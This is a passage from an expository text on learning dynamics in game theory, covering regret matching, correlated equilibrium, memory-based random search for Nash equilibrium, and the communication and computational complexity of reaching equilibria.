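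The 2012 survey goes further and calls the long-run statistics of regret matchers and of fully rational players "essentially indistinguishable". The frequencies of both groups satisfy the same incentive constraints, but the claim is too strong if it means that the frequencies are the same, since chicken alone has infinitely many correlated equilibria. Regret matchers need no prior, so their success does not show that people have a common one. But it gives someone who rejects the common prior another reason to take correlated equilibrium seriously, at least when people play the same game many times. Regret matching does not help with two strangers who meet once, because it relies on a history of play.

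### Random search with memory

Uncoupled rules can reach Nash equilibrium in some classes of games, including zero-sum games, two-person potential games (where a single function tracks what each player gains by switching actions), and games that can be solved by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. In these games, Ann can infer something about Bob's payoffs from her own, or she doesn't need to know them.

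Randomisation and memory help players reach Nash equilibrium in games of every kind. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell let the players randomise until they find an equilibrium. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether his own action is a best reply.

Players who remember only the previous day may never find an equilibrium in definite actions, even if one exists. In the following game it is (C, C):

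| | Bob: A | Bob: B | Bob: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: C** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell, at least one player is already giving a best reply. That player must not move, because the other player may also be giving a best reply, in which case they are at an equilibrium. To get from (A, C) to (C, C), Ann would have to move to C, but A is already a best reply for her, so she stays. At (A, A), only Bob can move, and reaching (C, C) would require both players to move. By the same reasoning, they never reach (C, C) from any other cell.

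Players who remember only the last two days of play can reach a pure Nash equilibrium in any game that has one, however many players there are. If no player changed his action between the two days and a player's own action is a best reply to the others, he repeats it. Otherwise he picks one of his actions at random. The players can therefore leave any combination of actions that is not an equilibrium. Sooner or later they play the same equilibrium two days in a row by chance, and then they stay there.

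For mixed equilibria, the players can look for a repeating block of K days. Each player checks whether the frequencies of his own actions in the block are approximately a best reply to the others' frequencies, and continues the pattern if they are. But the players' actions can be correlated even when their frequencies pass this check. In matching pennies, the players might alternate between both showing heads and both showing tails. Each shows heads half the time, so both continue the pattern, although Ann wins every day. Hart and Mas-Colell avoid this by having each player occasionally delay the pattern at random, which makes the players' actions independent in the long run.

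Even then, no rule that looks back over a fixed number of days can make the players' daily probabilities settle near an equilibrium in every game. Suppose both coins have shown heads for as long as Ann can remember. In matching pennies, this is bound to happen occasionally if both players keep randomising, and she should go on mixing about evenly. But if Bob simply likes heads, her equilibrium action is always to play heads. Her own payoffs and memories are the same in both cases, so her rule gives the same probabilities in both. She can avoid this problem if she can choose what to remember. Once the search succeeds, she stores the frequencies, stops updating her memory, and uses those frequencies as her probabilities from then on.

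These results show that uncoupled rules can reach Nash equilibrium, but the rules that succeed depend on blind search. Hart's *Nash Equilibrium and Dynamics* (2008) therefore claims only that no "general, natural dynamics" lead to Nash equilibrium. "General" means in all games, and "natural" means uncoupled, simple and efficient, without exhaustive search. What counts as natural is partly a matter of judgement, so the theorems support this conclusion without fully proving it. The strongest support comes from how long the search can take.

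### The cost of reaching each equilibrium

Hart and Yishay Mansour treated play as a form of communication. At first each player knows only his own payoffs, and the players exchange information through their actions until they reach an equilibrium. When n players have two actions each, each player's payoff function has 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a billion for thirty players. Hart and Mansour proved that the number of rounds needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with n, so in some games every uncoupled procedure takes essentially as long as exhaustive search. Rules based on regret reach an approximate correlated equilibrium in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with n, so each player uses only a tiny part of his payoff table.

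These bounds count the information that must pass between players, so faster computers would not help. A planner who knew everyone's payoffs would not need this communication, but would still have to compute the equilibrium. When the payoff tables are written out in full, linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium efficiently. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that no efficient method exists for finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, unless P = PPAD. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows an efficient general way to find it.

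They also examine dynamics that may use everyone's payoffs. A 2023 theorem gives a game with three actions per player in which even these dynamics cannot converge to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. That game relies on rare coincidences among its payoffs, and the theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such coincidences, moving straight towards an equilibrium works, but it requires computing the direction, which Biggar and colleagues show is as hard as finding the equilibrium itself. The direction determines a line containing the equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding it there.

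They conjecture more generally that if some dynamic reached a Nash equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were easy to compute, then P would equal PPAD. The conjecture is open. Such a dynamic might need exponentially many steps, so its existence would not immediately give an efficient way to compute equilibria.

Recent work on correlated equilibrium has mostly produced faster algorithms. Researchers had long suspected that correlated equilibrium was intractable in Bayesian games, where each player has a private type, such as how much a bidder values the object at an auction. Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, give an uncoupled procedure for these games. Each player runs several copies of a simpler learning rule and restarts them at different intervals. The number of rounds needed to come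 within ε of a correlated equilibrium is about log n / ε² raised to a power proportional to 1/ε, where n is now the number of actions. This bound does not depend on the number of possible types. Because 1/ε appears in the exponent, the procedure is fast only if the players can accept a fairly rough approximation.
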